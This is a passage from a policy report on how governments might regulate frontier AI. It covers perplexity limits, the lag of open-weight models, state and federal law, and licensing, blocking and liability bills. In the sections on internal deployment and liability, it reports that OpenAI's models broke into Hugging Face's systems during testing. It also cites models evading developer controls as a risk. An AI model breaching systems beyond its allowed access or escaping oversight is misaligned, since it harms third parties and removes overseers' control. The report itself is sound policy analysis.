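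Downloadable models give a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best downloadable models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that also held for the leading companies, the limit would at best halve the pace of progress. It might not hold, because companies would work harder on reinforcement learning once they could no longer lower perplexity.

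Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, as one part of a wider agreement with a reasonable outside judge. Their other main worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so progress could jump if the limit ended or one company broke it. They would therefore also restrict research on such methods, though this restriction would be much harder to enforce than a limit on finished models.

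Perplexity isn't ready to be a legal trigger. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's published proposals name no outside body to check the scores, so a law based on those scores would depend on each developer's unverified account of its own model. Kaplan's reply suggests evaluators who would work inside the companies. Until something like that exists, regulators could require developers to report perplexity along with compute and test results. A sudden fall in a company's reported perplexity would be a good reason to examine its next model closely, even if nobody could compare the figure with a rival's.

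### What can a trigger do if open models soon catch up?

Any trigger for the leading companies is useful only for a limited time, because other developers soon reach the same level and publish models that anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3 the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models overall. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

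Epoch AI's estimate implies that a downloadable model with hacking ability similar to Astra's would appear in March or April 2027, six or seven months after Astra. The UK's test results supported Astra's "critical" rating nearly three months into that period. If the gap in hacking ability had been only three months, the downloadable model would have appeared at about the same time as this public confirmation.

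A trigger can still give defenders some warning. If Astra's test results create a duty to tell hospitals and software companies what the model can do, those organizations have a few months to make repairs before criminals can run a similar model on their own computers. Regulators therefore have a reason to set the trigger at an early sign of danger and to act on the developer's own tests. The warning may be shorter than the average gap suggests, because one downloadable model could be unusually good at hacking.

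The rules also need a trigger for developers of downloadable models, and it has to apply before publication. A company can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and a user with some skill can train away a model's refusals. If a model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can still withdraw it or improve its safeguards. The EU act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Its rules cover anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026).

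Enforcing this against a foreign developer is harder. Hadfield proposes making businesses check that any model they buy is on the national register, much as employers check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. A foreign company that wanted American customers would then have to register. This could work well for banks and hospitals, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who had already downloaded the model.

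### Which government should act?

California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers, while the federal government has relied on voluntary review. The two laws have similar thresholds, and their remaining differences are fairly minor. For example, California normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. The usual objection to state laws is that they create a patchwork, and a developer can't practically build a different model for each state. Hadfield counts more than 1,000 state AI bills by mid-2025, but most bills never become law.

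Congress can preempt, or override, state laws, but the president can't do so alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt them. The order didn't repeal California's act, which took effect the following month.

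A national government is better placed than the states to test models for dangerous abilities. It has classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, there are too few skilled testers for every state to hire a team, and an AI attack on a power grid would cross state borders. Verifying that a model has such an ability makes the case for national testing considerably stronger. The case for national control is weaker for rules on how AI is used, because states already license doctors and regulate insurers, and would still have to if AGI were confirmed.

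National testing doesn't require Congress to abolish state laws. Congress could set minimum duties and let states add to them, or set a single standard that states may not exceed. California's act allows the state to accept an equivalent federal incident report in place of its own, so duplicate reporting is avoidable. A single standard would be simpler for developers, but if Congress preempted the state acts without replacing their duties, an announcement of more powerful AI would lead to fewer binding rules for the companies building it.

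An unverified AGI claim is therefore a poor reason for central control. It adds no evidence that state laws are failing, and officials who believe it have reason to be more careful about relying on one regulator. A single national agency can be captured, be underfunded, or misjudge a model. State laws provide some protection against that, though they also create extra compliance work.

The EU has partly centralised its AI oversight. Under the 2026 amendments, its AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A developer's chatbot and the model behind it then have one supervisor instead of several national ones. The EU made the change to clarify and simplify enforcement, and it didn't depend on any claim about AGI.

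Governments can share information without agreeing on a single law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and that officials in Brussels were looking towards a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. Both companies are American, but European networks are exposed to their models too. A common format for incident reports would let each government learn from the others even if they disagreed about other rules.

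Stricter rules need more international agreement. If only the United States required developers to report test results, it would still learn something useful about American models. But if it alone limited how capable new models could be, Chinese developers about three months behind could catch up and publish models that the limit didn't cover. They might slow down without American models to learn from, but that is uncertain. A lasting limit would need at least China's agreement and a way for each country to check the other's models.

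## Should a model need approval before it is used?

Congress could decide on its own whether American developers need permission to release a model, although a lasting international limit would need China's agreement. In the last months of 2026, members of Congress proposed measures ranging from outside testing to a permanent ban on superintelligence. The proposals differ mainly in who must provide proof before a company may use a model, and in what happens when the evidence is unclear.

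### Six controls, from disclosure to a ban

| Control | What the developer must do | Who must prove what | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and test results | The state must prove that a statement was false or misleading | California's frontier AI act |
| Notice | Tell the government about a model or an incident | Nobody has to prove that the model is safe or dangerous | The EU's rule that a developer must report a model within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold |
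| Review without a veto | Let officials test the model | Testers look for dangers, but the company may release the model whatever they find | The voluntary American review |
| Power to block | Stop if the government orders it to | The government must prove that the model is too dangerous | The SAFE AI Act draft |
| Licence | Wait for permission | The developer must prove that the model is safe enough | The MONITOR Act |
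| Ban | Not build the system at all | The government must prove that the system is of the banned kind, and safety is no defence | The Sanders and Casar bill |

The first two controls are already law in several places. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. The harder disagreements start with the power to block a company's model, which can keep its product off the market.

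The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous after testing it. The company could release the model if the government had to show that danger is more likely than not, but not if the company had to show a 95% chance that the model is safe. The two rules give opposite results whenever the chance of danger is between 5% and 50%. Frontier models may often be in that range, because even many tests that find no danger are only weak evidence that a model is safe.

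Legislators can also change the standard of proof without moving the burden. A law could leave the burden on the government but let it block a model by showing a 20% chance of disaster. That would be stricter than a licensing rule that required the developer to show only that the model was more likely than not to be safe.

Calling a model AGI does little to meet any of these burdens because the label identifies no danger, but a specific claim does much more. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, it supplied evidence that a government with the power to block the release could have used to do so. If the model had needed a licence, the same rating would have given OpenAI more to prove, because it would have had to show that its safeguards contained the ability it had described. Under a ban, a developer that announced it had built superintelligence would be admitting to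 an offence.

Stricter controls give developers more reason to keep quiet about what their models can do, so a law that relied on companies' announcements would soon lead to fewer announcements. A law would work better if it required the same tests for every model above a compute threshold, whatever the developer said about it.

### What the bills would do

Licensing had powerful support in 2023, when OpenAI advocated it for the most capable models, as CSIS recalls. Washington then turned against AI regulation. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and sets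 fines of at least $1 million a day, as LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, less than 0.4% of the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the senators were still pressing for a vote that September.

By then the House had its own bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill came only seven weeks after a 269-page discussion draft. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

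Two more bills followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone outside the company evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table also includes the ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed.

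| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft | Sanders and Casar bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Sanders and Casar |
| What it targets | Frontier models | Advanced models | Frontier models | Superintelligence |
| Main control | Evaluation, with a power to block | Licence before release | Federal safety standards, with a power to block | Permanent ban |
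| Who tests or enforces | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

Schiff's licence would be the largest formal change. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, but the public evidence shows only a voluntary review. If officials do have an informal veto, a statute would improve on it by setting out what a developer has to show.

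Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so independent evaluators could describe what a model can do but would have no common federal standard for passing or failing it. The SAFE draft would have the government set such standards.

SAFE would also put the testers inside the companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff, 2026). An embedded tester could follow a model for months, while the UK's AI Security Institute had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days. But people who work in a company's offices for years may come to share its views. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and limits how long each may stay at one site, and an AI regulator could do the same.

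### How dangerous is too dangerous?

The government's power to block a model is limited by the conditions for using it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the terms of a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

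Astra probably would not have met this condition when it was released. The government could have pointed to OpenAI's own rating, but OpenAI had blocked the most advanced cyber functions, and nobody had identified an imminent attack. Even the British results in December showed only that the model could break into a well-protected network with its safeguards off. The word "imminent" makes the power most useful after an attacker has started preparing, when blocking the release may be too late.

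Hashim, the editor of the newsletter Transformer, argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic replied that the bill reflected proposals it had advocated since June. It then said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). There is a reason to set a demanding condition for official action, since officials could use a vague one to punish a company they disliked. But a law can guard against that with a right of appeal and a duty to give reasons, while still letting officials act on a serious risk that isn't imminent.

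*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE draft's emergency power as targeted at models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". That sounds much like Anthropic's condition, but SAFE would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, so the government would not have to wait for an emergency.

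SAFE's worst problem is its timing. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures, including the standards and embedded testing, would take effect only after 18 months. OpenAI replaced Astra with a stronger model in less than three months. At that pace, it could make six such replacements before the standards applied, and the Secretary would have no embedded testers to help identify which models to halt. Congress could start the testing earlier, because testing needs fewer settled rules than the standards do.

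None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Of the three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, only the SAFE draft has sponsors from both parties.

### Banning something nobody can yet identify

The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The case for a ban is that a system far better than people at nearly everything might be impossible to control, so no licensing test could show it was safe. If that is right, the government gains nothing by letting developers try to prove that such a system is safe.

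It would be hard to show that a particular system is superintelligent. Existing tests can't settle whether Astra is generally intelligent, let alone whether a later model is far more capable than the best people. The department would also have to act before the system existed, and developers often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. In practice, the ban would have to rely on something measurable instead, such as a compute limit or a list of abilities, and most of the argument would be about where to set the threshold. Federal documents now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, which gives the drafters another reason to define the term carefully.

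### Models that never leave the company

A licence to release a model doesn't cover what its developer does with it beforehand. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. A developer could also keep a powerful model to itself and use it to build the next one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders in a September letter for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

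SAFE is the clearest of the bills on internal use, because its government evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release. Schiff's licence applies to release. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives) gives its purpose as federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI, which extends beyond release.

Even SAFE might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. A developer has to run a model to find out what it can do, so some of the danger comes before deployment. A deployment rule therefore needs to be paired with a containment rule, which would specify how well a developer must seal off the computers on which it tests an unfinished model.

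SAFE would go further and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, slow the development of AI. CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because companies could game any single measure of capability, a risk Kaplan raised about perplexity.

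Anthropic has tried something similar voluntarily. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend), and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

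The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals haven't stopped. The delay may still be worthwhile for the security work it allows, but it is a poor way to give the rest of the world more time.

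When a waiting period falls matters as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a company produces a new model every 90 days and must wait 30 days before selling each one. Customers get every model a month late, but the company can keep developing at the same pace. If it must instead wait 30 days before using each model internally, and needs that model to start work on the next, the cycle lengthens to 120 days and the company produces three models a year instead of four. The actual loss would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. A review before internal use would therefore slow AI development more than a review before release. People who fear an intelligence explosion would benefit from that delay, but it would be a drawback for everyone else.

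### Europe's power to test what is already on sale

The European Union relies on inspection after release. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents a company has supplied aren't enough to show whether it is obeying the act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give the legal basis and reasons for its demand, and it can fine a company that refuses access.

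If the Commission finds a serious risk, Article 93 lets it require the company to reduce that risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission bears the burden of proof, as with an American power to block, but the model is normally on sale while the Commission gathers evidence.

Inspecting models after release avoids delaying the many that turn out to be harmless, and inspectors can learn from how people use them. It works reasonably well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for one that people have already downloaded. It also gives attackers weeks to use a model before the inspection ends. If an inspection had begun on the day of Astra's release and taken as long as the British institute took to publish, it would have ended just after OpenAI launched a replacement. Article 92 probably wouldn't cover a model that a company kept for its own research, because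 the act mainly regulates models on the EU market.

An AGI announcement could reasonably lead the Commission to ask questions, and the act provides for a structured dialogue with the company before any demand for access. These steps take little effort, so they suit an unverified claim. The announcement alone would not justify a recall.

### Could lawsuits do the job instead?

Under liability, a company needs no permission but pays for the harm it causes. One advantage over approval is that officials don't have to predict what might go wrong. Another is that the company, which knows most about its model, has a reason to look for dangers that no government test covers.

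Several proposals would make such lawsuits easier. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Injured people could sue a developer over a defective design, a failure to warn, or a broken promise about what the product does. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Senate negotiators also wanted a duty of care for AI companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

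SAFE's rule best fits the incidents of 2026, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems, but product liability is an awkward basis for Hugging Face's claim because it had not bought a defective product from OpenAI. Under SAFE, it might only have to show that the models caused the breach and how much the breach cost.

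A developer's own claims would help the people suing it. If it tells customers that its model can do a lawyer's job, a court can compare that promise with the model's work. A company that has rated its model "critical" for hacking could hardly argue later that a cyberattack was unforeseeable. Like blocking powers, this legal risk gives developers a reason not to make such ratings unless the law requires them.

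Liability stops working when the loss is larger than the company can pay. Suppose a precaution reduces the probability of a disaster by d, and the disaster would cost H. Society gains dH on average. A company with assets of A can't lose more than A, so its own expected saving is only

d × (the smaller of H and A).

Suppose a company worth $850 billion, roughly OpenAI's valuation in June 2026, could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion, and a $20 billion precaution would reduce the risk from 2% to 1%. The precaution would save society an expected $100 billion (1% of $10 trillion), far more than it costs. It would save the company only $8.5 billion (1% of $850 billion), so a company that considered only its own money would refuse. Stricter liability wouldn't help, since the company can't pay more than it has.

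The real figures would be worse, because a company's valuation depends on its future profits, and after a disaster its shares might be nearly worthless. Insurance can add to the money available and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the company, but insurers also limit what they will pay. American law requires nuclear power plants to have both a licence and insurance, and the same combination seems right for the most dangerous AI models. Liability may well be enough for ordinary losses, such as the cost of cleaning up a break-in.

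The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on one proposed framework, says liability for severe harms is the part that would give a developer's other duties consequences. It also warns that the framework states liability as a single principle and leaves the workable standard for later. A court would need to know, for instance, whether a developer that followed every federal standard is still liable if a criminal used its model.

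### Four objections to approval

Opponents of approval argue that it would let China overtake the United States. This objection is weak against a review lasting a few weeks before release, since American companies would keep developing in the meantime, but much stronger against SAFE's limits on growth. If an ability doubled every four months in China and a limit let it double only every eight months in the United States, then after two years it would have grown 64-fold in China and eightfold in the United States. Chinese developers might slow down too, but a government that imposed such a limit alone would take a considerable risk. CAISI could reduce the risk by applying the limit only to automated research, where the danger is greatest, or only once China accepts a similar one.

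A second worry is that there aren't enough skilled testers. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a review requirement binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. But there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government could probably do the work itself faster and more independently than a new private industry could. A bill that the Cato Institute analysed would raise CAISI's budget to $100 million a year, which Cato thinks is well over its expected costs. Hiring experts would still take time, so the law also has to specify what happens when testers miss a deadline. An understaffed agency would end up approving every model if a missed deadline allowed the sale to go ahead, or blocking every model if the developer had to wait. A short extension, available only when early tests have found something worrying, would be a reasonable compromise.

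Private evaluators may not be independent of the companies whose models they test. Safety claims now depend on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That would rule out a bonus for a good report, but a laboratory could still switch to a more lenient evaluator. The federation wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. If the clearinghouse also assigned them to laboratories, evaluators would have much less reason to be lenient.

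Secrecy is a harder problem, because some tests must stay secret to remain useful. A developer can't easily contest a refusal based on a test it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials refused because of safety or politics. Winter and Bullock's worry about officials misusing their powers applies to licences more than to almost anything else on their list. Still, the government can publish its standards, its decisions and a summary of its reasons while withholding the test itself, and judges can examine classified evidence in private. The voluntary review has no such protections, so a public licensing law could leave developers less exposed to arbitrary pressure than they are now.

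Finally, a licence may protect the companies that already have one. Large developers can afford lawyers and withstand long delays, and suspicion is fair when a market leader asks for licensing, as OpenAI did in 2023. A high compute threshold partly addresses this concern, since a company that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations is not a small business. Anthropic's draft suggests that leading developers now worry more about the government blocking their own models than about keeping rivals out.

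The objection remains strong for developers of downloadable models. They can't promise to monitor users or withdraw a faulty version, so a licence that required either would shut them out, and most of their models are probably harmless. But prior approval also matters most for these models, because regulators can't recall them after release. Under a fair rule, these developers would have to submit evidence only about dangerous abilities, from tests on a version of the model trained not to refuse requests. The regulator would approve any model that wasn't substantially more dangerous than those people could already download.
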